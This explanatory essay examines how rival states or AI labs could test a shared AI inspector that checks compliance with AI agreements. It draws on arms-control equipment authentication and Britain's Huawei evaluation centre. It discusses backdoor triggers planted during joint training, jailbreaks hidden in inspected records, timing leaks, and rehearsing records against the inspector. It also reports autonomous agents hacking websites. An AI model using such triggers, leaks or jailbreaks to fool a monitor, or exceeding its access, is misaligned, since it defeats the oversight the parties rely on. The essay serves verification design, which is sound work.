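# How Rival Parties Can Test a Shared AI Inspector Before Adopting It

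## The shared inspector and the two sides that must accept it

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that two rivals would use to check whether each keeps the rules they have agreed on. The rivals might be two states, such as the United States and China, or two competing AI laboratories. The inspector would read records that neither rival is willing to show the other, and it would report only violations. The idea belongs to a young research field on how countries could verify agreements about AI, where the evidence of good behaviour (training data, code, the models themselves) is also what each side most wants to hide.

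Neither rival would adopt the inspector on the other's word, so each would first run its own acceptance test. It would try to break the inspector, looking for mistakes, leaks and hidden behaviour that favours the other side. There is no known public case of two rivals doing this, so the relevant experience comes from work on arms-control equipment, AI auditing, software testing and cryptography.

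### A, B and rule 3

Suppose two sides, A and B, sign an agreement with seven rules on how they train AI models. For any training run above an agreed amount of computation, Rule 3 requires the developer to pause at fixed intervals and test whether the model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, includes rules much like this one among its examples.

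A, the inspected side, keeps the code, data, intermediate copies of the model and test results from its training runs. The inspector runs on a computer that both sides have examined. It reads A's records and sends B a single message, either "no violation" or "violation of rule k", where k is a number from one to seven. The operators then wipe the inspector's memory. The following week, the same system reads B's records and reports to A, which is now the inspecting side, the one relying on the result.

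An AI inspector can do only part of verification. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: that the declared work happened as described, that it complies with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. An AI that reads records can settle whether declared work complies, and it might help to catch false declarations. It cannot find a data centre whose records nobody gives it. A cheater will target whichever check is easiest to beat, so B would need satellites, informants and chip counts even if the inspector were flawless.

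### Why give the job to an AI

Baker and colleagues compare fixed programs, human auditors and AI auditors as ways to run the checks. A fixed program follows steps written in advance, so its programmer must foresee the forms a violation could take. Suppose A's records show one training run that stops just under the rule 3 threshold, and another that starts an hour later from the file the first run produced. A program that compares each run with the threshold passes both. A human auditor would ask whether they are really one run and design a new check on the spot. But human auditors also leave with the memory of what they saw. An AI auditor could follow up on an oddity as a person would, and its operators could then erase what it had read.

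Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make a similar proposal for testing a rival's model for dangerous abilities. Good testing can require repeated experiments, retraining, and direct access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Countries would find it hard to trust a foreign government's employees with that. They suggest that the two countries jointly build an "Evaluations Bot" that both trust to do the testing and that releases only a harmless final result. In November 2024 they rated the wider idea, AI systems that work on secret data and output only a non-sensitive answer, as moderately feasible and one to four years away.

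Baker and colleagues, who are among the proponents, write that it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for the role, and they base their detailed designs on the assumption that neither human nor AI auditors may be available. Scher and Thiergart say the approach depends on whether such systems can be competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries. They add that a model capable enough for a given task may not be one that anybody should trust with that task. That concern remained in 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The inspector would also need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model drop its rules. In the example, A could hide a jailbreak in its own training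 records for the inspector to read.

Testing matters so much here mainly because A and B can check an AI inspector's memory wipe by reading the code, but need experiments to check its judgement. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* for machines over people because programmers can write code that remembers and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires, and both sides can examine this code down to the byte. That is a strong argument for ordinary code, but an AI inspector is only partly ordinary code. Both sides can read every line of the software that loads the records, passes on the verdict and clears the memory. The model itself is a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell from them what it will do with a record it has never seen.

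Some writers doubt that the inspector is worth this trouble. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China instead place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and work logs. It argues that states can already steal most of these companies' secrets, so open access would give away little more. If so, there is much less reason to use the AI inspector for commercial training runs. The argument is weaker where the same data centres do military or intelligence work, which Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* to make the problem hard. The commentary also suggests that inspectors might direct "trusted external AIs" to search the company's data, and the two rivals would still need a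 way to come to trust those AIs.

### Two opposite fears

When the inspector reads A's records, A worries that B will learn more than the agreement allows, a flaw called a leak. The inspector's narrow output greatly reduces this risk. Eight possible messages carry at most three bits, since 2³ = 8, and with K rules the limit is log₂(K + 1) bits per inspection. Scher and Thiergart put the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released, at roughly 800 gigabytes, so sending a model that size out through the verdicts would take about two trillion inspections. Small secrets can still leak. If someone has arranged for the inspector to answer a different question in place of the one about rule 3, one bit is enough to tell B whether A is training a model for submarine warfare. These limits cover only the official message, and the system might reveal information in other ways, such as how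 long it takes.

A also worries about a false alarm, a report of a violation that did not happen. Baker and colleagues list responses a verifying party could make to ambiguous signs of cheating, in rising order of severity: ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, demand that computing clusters pause, and impose partial penalties. A could therefore lose weeks of work at its data centres because of a false alarm. A false alarm could also open A's records to people, so a rival who wanted to see them could find one useful.

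B fears the opposite error, a miss, in which A has broken rule 3 but the inspector reports nothing. Some misses will come from incompetence, but B will worry most about those caused by a hidden trigger, or backdoor. This is an input pattern that A planted during the inspector's development and that turns the verdict to "no violation" whenever it appears in the records. Joint development gives A an opportunity to plant one, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns of "verification backdoors" that would let a rival feign compliance. Scher and Thiergart are therefore too quick to suggest that the joint design process could give both countries faith that their bot contains no backdoor for leaking secrets. Elsewhere in their report, they worry that a state could train a model to ignore its behaviour rules on seeing a password.

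Arms control has had to deal with both fears in physical equipment, such as radiation detectors that confirm the presence of a warhead without revealing its design. In certification, the inspected side satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to admit and will not give away secrets. In authentication, the inspecting side satisfies itself that the equipment measures what it should and that the reading is genuine. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly observation aircraft over their territory, addresses the concern behind certification by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so the host knows the limit of what the visitors can see.

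With detectors, the roles are fairly clear because one party owns the warhead and the other wants the reading. In a reciprocal agreement, A must both certify the inspector for the weeks when it reads A's records and authenticate the same inspector for the weeks when it reads B's. False alarms don't fit neatly into either job, because they are a matter of accuracy, like authentication, but they harm the inspected side. The two jobs also conflict, because an inspector that may read and follow up on more is harder to cheat but has more information to leak. The same conflict arises in deciding whether to publish the inspector's design, where Baker and colleagues lean towards opening some details to outside scrutiny and keeping others secret.

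### Why each side would want its own test

The record of arms control suggests that A and B would not hand the testing to a neutral body and accept its word. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in a database of arms-control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements (95%), the parties inspected each other. In agreements among many states, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26%, and an existing outside organisation did it in 21%.

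These figures come from a short research sprint, and the 99 mechanisms belong to only 31 agreements, so a single treaty can count several times and the 61 cases are not independent decisions. But the gap is large and has a sensible explanation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which uses the same database, observes that two parties can manage mutual inspection, while hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. It also describes two-party inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

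The Americans at Votkinsk relied on their own observations. With a shared inspector, A and B would both depend on one machine that belongs to neither of them, and each side's own people would examine it in the acceptance test. A third party might still help with the inspections themselves. Baker and colleagues note that an inspected side may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith, but that such bodies take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of a major state. Those services also employ many of the people best able to find a hidden trigger, which is one more reason for a state to do its own testing.

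### Hash commitments

A and B also need to know that the inspector they tested is the one that runs. The standard tool for this is a hash commitment. A hash function is a public algorithm that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight in the inspector changes the string, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same string or to recover the file from the string. So a side can publish the string now and show the file later, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the file has not changed. A side can also commit to a written finding without disclosing it, provided that it adds a long random number to the finding before hashing it. Otherwise the rival could hash likely guesses until one matched. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so an inspector that already had a backdoor when it was hashed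 would still pass this check.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By late November 2026 the shared inspector was still a proposal. The United States and China had begun to talk about AI but not, as far as public accounts show, about an inspector. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military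 SI*. An inspector needs an agreed text to check against, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in remarks The Straits Times carried before the Shenzhen meeting.

The technical side had got a little further. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a pilot in which the parties examined a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without seeing each other's data. They used a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs approved code on data the machine's owner cannot read. The pilot tested only the kind of hardware an inspector might run on, and the parties were not rivals. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current enclaves against a determined United States or China. Harack and colleagues judge that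 states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues recommend that this effort begin with development and pilots, and that the best teams available, perhaps from intelligence agencies, then attack the designs before anyone manufactures or adopts them.

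## What counts as a disqualifying flaw

If B tests the inspector with a record of a broken rule and the inspector clears it, B may take this as proof that A rigged the inspector, while A may call it an ordinary error. Unless the two parties have already agreed which errors they will tolerate, the test will only start another argument.

Nuclear arms control has faced a version of this problem. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, discussed radiation detectors that would show American inspectors in Russia only a red or a green light. Hardware and procedures called an information barrier would keep the secret measurements inside the machine. Kouzes and Fuller define authentication as showing that the system was assembled as designed, functions as designed, and has no hidden features that let through material that does not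 match the declaration. The inspecting side therefore has to look for both accidental flaws and a "hidden switch", a covert feature that someone built in to gain an advantage.

### Four kinds of flaw

Misses, false alarms, leaks and hidden triggers all need slightly more precise definitions before anyone can test for them. A and B should count misses and false alarms separately for each rule, so that if A broke only rule 3 and the inspector reports rule 5, that is a miss on rule 3 and a false alarm on rule 5. A leak counts whether it comes from the verdict or from anything else B can observe.

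The hidden trigger can cause misses, false alarms or leaks. In deciding whether to refuse the inspector, it is more useful to ask whether anybody can cause such an error at will than whether A planted the trigger deliberately. B could rarely prove that A planted anything, and A could cheat just as well with a weakness it stumbled on in an honestly built model. Causing an error at will means having a method of choosing or altering records that produces the error nearly every time while the records still serve their purpose. For a miss, this means the training run must still have happened and still have broken rule 3. An ordinary error rate measures how often the inspector is wrong on records that nobody arranged to fool it.

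### Fifty chances to catch one violation

Suppose A breaks rule 3 and the violation shows up in 50 records. The inspector misses 90% of violating records, but it reports a violation if it recognises any one of them. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so even this poor inspector would catch A about 99.5% of the time.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a classifier that would read the inputs and outputs of a rival's deployed models. They suggest that a high miss rate could be acceptable, because an effective violation takes many queries and the discovery of even one would have serious consequences. The arithmetic supports this as long as the misses are independent.

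Now suppose A knows a phrase that makes the inspector pass any record containing it. If A puts the phrase in all 50 records, the inspector will miss all 50 every time. Even if B insisted on an inspector that ordinarily misses only 1% of violating records, A's phrase would still work on every one.

Misses can also cluster without any sabotage. Suppose the inspector recognises 20% of the records for half of the ways of breaking rule 3, and none for the other half. Its overall miss rate is still 90%, but it now overlooks an entire violation about half the time. If A can work out which half the inspector can't recognise, the inspector will overlook all of A's violations. Similarly, Baker and colleagues put the chance that verification as a whole detects a violation at roughly that of the weakest check. B should therefore care less about the average miss rate than about the miss rate on the kind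 of violation the inspector handles worst.

There is indirect evidence that language models have blind spots of this sort. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at rough numerical estimates by teams of models. Within a team, the answers to a question scattered independently around their mean, but the mean was often wrong. Two different models' mean errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Averaging more answers, whether from the same model or another, therefore reduces the scatter but leaves most of the shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer, although the first paper found no clear effect of model family. Neither paper tested models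 on compliance records, but their results are a good reason not to trust a figure reached by multiplying 0.9 by itself 50 times, which assumes that errors are independent.

### Ten accusations a day

A false-alarm rate that looks harmless can still produce many false accusations. An inspector that reads a million records a day and raises one false alarm per 100,000 will falsely accuse A ten times a day.

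One remedy is to require several alarms before acting. Apple (2021) designed such a system to find known images of child sexual abuse in customers' online photo libraries. In a trial on 100 million innocent photographs, its matching software made three false matches. Apple then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and required 30 matches in an account before it could decrypt any of the matched images. It calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion. Staff would also check the images before reporting anyone.

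If A and B borrowed the threshold of 30 and the false alarms were independent, innocent records would reach it on about one day in four million. But the 50-record violation would also almost always go undetected. At a 90% miss rate, it adds an average of five genuine alarms to the ten false ones, and the total reaches 30 less than one time in a thousand. Scher and Thiergart's tolerance for misses therefore also depends on a single alarm being enough to act on, which it isn't when there are ten false alarms a day. They call for a check of whatever the classifier flags, perhaps by a multinational committee working on isolated computers, but admit that this may be hard to do without leaking secrets. At ten false alarms a day, the committee would read 3,650 of A's innocent records a year.

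All of this concerns accidental errors. After Apple's matching code became public, anonymous people took less than 48 hours to construct images that falsely matched a chosen target, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), and they published a toolkit for making more. Apple's false-match rate of three in 100 million was an honest measurement of ordinary photographs, but it didn't measure how easily somebody could cause a false match on purpose.

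### How many bits count as a leak

The three-bit ceiling on the official message does not tell A which secrets the bits might reveal. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, propose a measure for this. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Call the secret X and the thing the inspecting side sees Y. The mutual information between them is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It depends on what the inspecting side already believed, which the inspected side cannot know, so the proposal takes the worst case over all possible beliefs p(x):

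I*(X; Y) = max over p(x) of Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

One test used a simulated container that should hold caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The owner wants to hide which of the two it holds, so the detector displays only "valid" or "invalid". At one detector setting, the display could still reveal nearly 0.8 bits of this one-bit secret. This can happen when the rival has other sources of information. If the rival already believes that the container holds either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium, they can infer cobalt from a "valid" result. With a narrower range of accepted readings, the display leaked very little and still gave useful information about whether the item was genuine.

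A is in a similar position. B's spies may report that A either kept rule 3 while using one training method or broke it while using another. B could then infer the method from a "no violation" result. Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that a barrier leaks nothing only when the secret and the reported fact are statistically independent. Requiring zero leakage would therefore disqualify nearly any useful inspector, so A and B need to agree on a limit above zero bits. They also need to agree on which secrets to measure leakage for, but a list of A's secrets would itself reveal information. Listing broad categories, such as military uses or training methods, would reveal less.

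Tests on ordinary cases can miss a planted leak, just as they can miss a planted error. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) describes image scanners trained to match known illegal pictures and, secretly, to recognise a chosen person's face. In one comparison, the scanners with the hidden purpose made about 2,774 false matches and those without it about 2,873. That difference was well within the spread between models, so someone who tested only for false alarms would have had no reason to suspect anything.

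### The agreed checker

Every figure above assumes that somebody knows which records really break a rule. For a radiation detector, physical measurements can show whether its readings are right. In Kouzes and Fuller's procedure, the inspecting side measures unclassified reference sources on a separate system, with full access to the raw data, and then uses them to test the detector. For an AI inspector, the correct answers come from the agreed checker, the procedure that both sides accept for deciding whether a test case breaks the rules. Where rule 3 sets an amount of computation, the checker can be a few lines of arithmetic. The duty to pause and test the model is harder to check, because it is unclear, for example, whether asking the model ten easy questions about weapons during a pause counts as testing it.

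Until the rule answers that, nobody can say whether an inspector that passes A's record has made a mistake. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three leading models of the time judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the responses, and most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from judges overlooking something. The researchers built their scenarios to set values against each other, so everyday cases would probably produce less disagreement, but acceptance testers will also look for awkward cases. B can't hold an inspector to a miss rate of 1% if the checkers differ on a quarter of the cases.

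Better drafting can greatly reduce disagreement over how to apply a rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five models 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The researchers then had another model reword five contentious rules, and disagreement almost vanished. When a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a duty not to "promote or condone" it, disagreement between twelve styles of interpretation fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 an even split. Most of the people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But a rule that requires opposition surely demands more than one that forbids promotion, and a rival's lawyers would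 notice. Rewording can also make a rule stricter. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on all cybersecurity content is easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations, but it also forbids harmless work.

### Why the list comes first

A and B have to agree on the checker and the list of disqualifying flaws before either sees a result, because afterwards each will know which answer suits it. A side that has lost interest in the agreement will treat a trivial miss as disqualifying, and a side that badly wants it will leave a serious leak to be fixed in the next version. The sides also have reasons to hide different flaws, which makes late bargaining over definitions worse.

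A list of disqualifying flaws might let either side refuse the inspector if that side's testers demonstrate a method that hides nine out of ten violations of any one rule, if the inspector raises more than one false alarm per ten million ordinary records, or if it could, in the worst case, leak more than a tenth of a bit per inspection about any listed category. These numbers are only illustrations, and how much testing it takes to show that an inspector meets them is a separate question. The first condition applies to each method individually, not to an average across methods, because a violator needs only one that works.

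A and B could keep a little flexibility by fixing the outcome they will tolerate and letting the engineers choose the settings that achieve it. In its document, Apple reserved the right to change its threshold of 30 matches but promised never to set it below the level that kept the risk of wrongly flagging an account under one in a trillion.

### Hard cases

If the inspector passes the two linked training runs, each under the rule 3 threshold, it has not clearly missed anything, because honest experts could disagree about whether they are two permitted runs or one forbidden run. The fault is in the rule, which should say whether a run that continues from a saved file counts as the same run. But if disputed cases never counted as flaws, either side could hide a real flaw by finding an expert to disagree. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour, a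 doctrine that He and colleagues recommend as a model for AI rules. A and B could do something similar. If their experts still disagree after a fixed period, the case does not count as a flaw, but the inspector stops enforcing that rule until both sides have reworded it and tested again. Neither side then gains much from pretending that a rule is unclear.

Contrived false alarms are harder to judge. A's testers might find that a certain string of nonsense characters, which no normal training log would contain, makes the inspector report a violation of rule 2. Whether this disqualifies the inspector depends on who could insert the string. Developers train models partly on text from the public web, where B can publish whatever it likes, so if the inspector reads A's training data, B may be able to trigger an accusation whenever it wants. That should disqualify the inspector. If only A's own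 staff could insert the string, A can avoid the accusation by leaving it out. B would still have to worry that A could trigger so many false alarms that B stopped taking them seriously. *Bugs in our Pockets* raises the same possibility of people overwhelming Apple's detectors.

Response time counts as a leak under the definition above, since B can observe when the verdict arrives. If B can tell apart 1,024 different delays, each inspection could leak ten extra bits. With A's records read every other week, that makes 260 bits a year, slightly more than a 256-bit encryption key. Releasing every verdict at the same hour would mostly fix this without changing the model, so the list should apply to the whole installation and not just the model. B would still learn something from an inspection that overran the hour. The sides could add a ninth message, "not finished", which raises the ceiling from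 3 bits to about 3.17. They would then have to decide how many unfinished inspections B must accept before it may treat them as misses.

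## Making sure both sides test the inspector that will be used

Suppose B tests the inspector for three months and finds no disqualifying flaw. A week later, an inspector in A's data centre reads A's records and reports "no violation". B can rely on that verdict only if it came from the inspector B tested, but A has had sole access to the machine for a week and could have altered or replaced the inspector.

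B wants to examine the machine last, because A could tamper with it after any earlier examination. A also wants to go last, because B could use its examination to hide something in the machine that leaks A's secrets. Taking turns doesn't solve this, because each extra turn for one side gives the other a reason to ask for another.

### The Los Alamos procedure

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around this for radiation detectors. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. With A as the inspected side, their procedure runs as follows:

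1. A and B design the detector together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each keeps an identical reference copy, or "gold copy".
2. A privately certifies several copies, satisfying itself that none of them will give away its secrets.
3. B picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. The two sides store the rest as spares under a joint seal.
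4. B does whatever it likes to the copies it took home. The simplest check is whether they match the documented design.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at A's site, probably shortly before the inspection.
6. They use it.

A gets the last private look at every copy, including the one B will rely on. But A doesn't know which copy B will use and which B will take apart, so A risks getting caught if it tampers with any of them.

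MacArthur and colleagues don't calculate the odds of successful tampering. If A certifies ten copies, and B uses one and takes another home to examine, A does best by tampering with five. This gives it a 28% chance (5/10 × 5/9) that B uses a bad copy and takes home a good one. If B takes three home, A does best by tampering with two, which gives it a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance of being caught. In the remaining cases, the bad copies stay in storage. These figures assume that B's engineers always recognise a bad copy. B could check that by having one team alter some copies and another look for the changes without knowing which copies were altered, much as Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, recommends for treaty equipment in general.

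The procedure also depends on nobody swapping the chosen copy between steps 3 and 6. B has to guard it inside A's building, which MacArthur and colleagues call extremely difficult, so B will care a great deal about seals and tamper-evident cases.

MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody had fully tried joint development, and random selection could become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes. They knew of no comprehensive study of what on-site testing a host would allow. A proper test needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium, all of it in A's building, and it is hard to put a test sample into the detector without A knowing which one it is. An AI inspector is easier to test on site, because B can write realistic fake records at home and bring them on a disc. Perhaps the most important limit is that they assume both sides want the agreement to succeed, which could well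 be untrue of two rivals.

### Black boxes and vetoes

The Los Alamos procedure also forbids either side from putting a "black box" into the design, meaning any element, open or hidden, that the other side does not fully understand. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) applies the same thinking to chips and suggests that an older processor might be better than a newer, more powerful one because it has fewer unnecessary features to examine.

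Either side can also veto the design. MacArthur and colleagues use this to answer the complaint that the host demands total confidence in the equipment while the monitor has to settle for "appropriate" confidence. If the monitor isn't satisfied, nobody uses the system. The host also knows it will be the monitor on the next visit, which discourages it from abusing its position.

Taken literally, the black-box rule would forbid an AI inspector altogether, because nobody fully understands a large model's weights. The rule stops one side from bringing in a part that the other cannot examine, and it ensures that both sides know what every part does. A and B can keep the first protection by training the model together and each holding all the weights. They have to give up the second and rely on testing. Random selection cannot replace testing, because a trigger that A planted during joint training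 would be in all ten copies and in the gold copy.

### What Norway and the United Kingdom learned

In 2007 Norway and the United Kingdom began building a detector of this kind together. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe two prototypes, one built in each country from a single joint design. Each showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared material and a red light if it didn't, then deleted its data. Inspectors could apply random selection to parts instead of whole machines by asking the host to swap any module before use, then taking the removed module away to check it.

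Both prototypes worked in a field exercise in Norway in June 2009, in which one country played a fictional nuclear power and the other played its inspectors. But the players only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment, so the exercise shows little about whether real rivals would have trusted the equipment.

The engineers later wrote the detector's software twice to see which version was easier to authenticate, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but a compiler must translate for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the machine runs. The engineers also measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested the revised analysis on standard samples in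 2014.

After eight years, the two countries still called their device a research tool. They described authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, as "elaborate and time-consuming". They thought joint design helped, but wanted it to start from a thorough specification covering the data, the analysis, the hardware and the software. A and B should expect to take longer, because the two countries were friendly and their device only checks the ratio of two plutonium isotopes.

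### Why a file is easier than a detector

Brotz, who works at Sandia, distinguishes two ways of checking equipment. In a functional comparison, engineers work out what the equipment does and compare that with what it should do, which always leaves some doubt. In an exact comparison, they check it bit by bit, or by its hash, against a copy they already trust. A and B can each hold exactly the same weights, whereas nobody can make two detectors identical down to the atom.

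This removes much of the last-access problem for the model. A and B can each test their own copy at home in any way they like, without touching the file that they will install. They do the functional comparison once, as the acceptance test, and it leaves some doubt. Before every inspection they recompute the hash, which is an exact comparison and leaves practically no doubt.

They do need to trust whatever computes the hash. A computer that A has altered could display the right string while running a different file. Even if B asked for the hash of the file combined with a new random number, which would make a stored answer useless, the computer could compute it from a clean copy kept for that purpose. It would be better for B to read the file with its own equipment before any of A's records go in, while the machine holds nothing secret. If the file is on write-once discs, neither side can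 change it, and A can read it afterwards with its own equipment.

That leaves the computer. Brotz counts equipment as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, even if that side bought it in a shop. So A and B could use the Los Alamos procedure here. They would buy more computers than they need, A would certify them, and B would choose which to use and which to take apart. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes an arrangement that might complement this, in which one party supplies the module it cares most about and the other can still trust that module. In the inspector, A might supply the part that sends out the verdict, and B the part that checks the hash.

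### What A and B should fingerprint

The weights are only one of the things that decide a verdict. Someone who cannot touch them could still change the result elsewhere.

| Part of the inspector | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Add a hidden trigger |
| Instructions and the text of the rules | Tell the model to disregard training runs labelled as trials |
| Settings, such as the maximum length of a record | Make the inspector skip the end of long records |
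| Tools and reference files | Undercount computation, so that a run appears to stay below the rule 3 threshold |
| Code that loads the records | Drop files before the model reads them |
| Code that turns the model's answer into a message | Send the wrong message, or use its timing to leak |
| Operating system, software libraries and the compilers that built them | Do any of the above |
| Chips and the software stored inside them | Do any of the above |

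A and B can hash every file in these categories, list the hashes in a fixed order and hash the list. The resulting 256-bit string covers everything except the chips' circuits, which they have to check by examining randomly selected chips at home. Secure enclaves can sign a statement of the code they are running, but trusting that signature requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is American, China will see the enclave as a black box supplied by the other side.

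### The same record, two verdicts

Copies of the inspector with matching fingerprints can still give different verdicts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers can turn this randomness off or fix the seed, the starting number that determines the random choices.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps matters. In the common 64-bit number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the version of the software and the number of records the model is handling at once. The differences are usually tiny, but one of them can change which word the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ.

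This matters to the acceptance test because B might find a miss at home that A cannot reproduce on site, and A may then accuse B of inventing it. The sides can reduce such disputes by using one type of chip, freezing the software and processing one record at a time, though this slows the inspector. They can also run each record five times and take the majority verdict. If the inspector flags a certain violation 90% of the time, the majority will flag it about 99% of the time. For a record that it flags half the time, the majority is no better than a single run.

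A could also exploit the variation. If a violating record has a 10% chance of passing and A can restart an inspection by claiming it crashed, A will get a clean verdict after ten attempts on average. The agreement should therefore limit restarts and report each one to B. A can also rehearse, because it has an exact copy of the inspector, unlike a warhead owner facing someone else's detector. If A knows the seed, it can reword its records and test them on its own copy until they pass.

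Hash commitments can make rehearsal harder. A first gives B the hash of the records it will submit. Each side then picks a long random number and sends the other a hash of it. They reveal both numbers and combine them to make the seed. Neither side can steer the result, and A learns the seed too late to change its records. A could still find a wording that passes with almost any seed, but that is an ordinary weakness of the model, and the acceptance test has to look for it.

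### The Huawei centre

Britain spent years trying to check software from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company it did not fully trust. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff of about 40 who examined its source code needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre's work every year. Huawei did not inspect Britain in return.

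The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It lowered this to "limited assurance" in 2018 and kept that assessment in its *Annual Report 2019*.

Poor engineering caused much of the trouble, but some of it was the last-access problem. The centre read source code, while the equipment in British networks ran binaries, the machine-readable files that compilers produce from source code. Reviewers can normally check that the two match by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results, but this didn't work with Huawei's products. Some of its compilers produced different output from the same code, its build machines contained leftovers from earlier projects, and components with the same version number differed significantly. After more than eight years, the board still could not be confident that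 the code the centre had read was the code in use. The centre did get a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions that their networks didn't have.

The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. But defects like these would make sabotage easier to hide, since reviewers who can't match honest software to its source code can't tell when a mismatch comes from tampering.

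The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* showed progress. The centre had matched eight builds to their source code, though each match was a special project and not a routine result of Huawei's process, and the board still offered only limited assurance. The board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded eight builds that met the standard during 2020 and left "limited assurance" out of its summary, but it found no overall improvement in software quality. Linking source code to binaries gives no assurance about quality or security, as the board had warned in 2019, and neither does a matching hash.

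A and B have an advantage over Huawei's reviewers, who were trying to add repeatable builds to products designed without them. According to the board, a well-managed modern process links source to binary as a side effect. Kouzes and colleagues likewise say that the most important time to think about authentication is during initial design, and that reviewers need the same compilers as the developers.

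This works for the inspector's ordinary code but not for its weights. To rebuild the weights, B would have to repeat the whole training run and get the same billions of numbers. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model and of which model produced a given output, but for now A and B would have to treat the finished weights as the reference and test those.

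### What forces a new test

Kouzes and colleagues require monitors to authenticate a system again after any repair or upgrade, and to some degree whenever stored equipment has not stayed protected. An AI inspector needs a similar rule. A changed fingerprint is the obvious trigger for retesting, but some changes need less testing than others.

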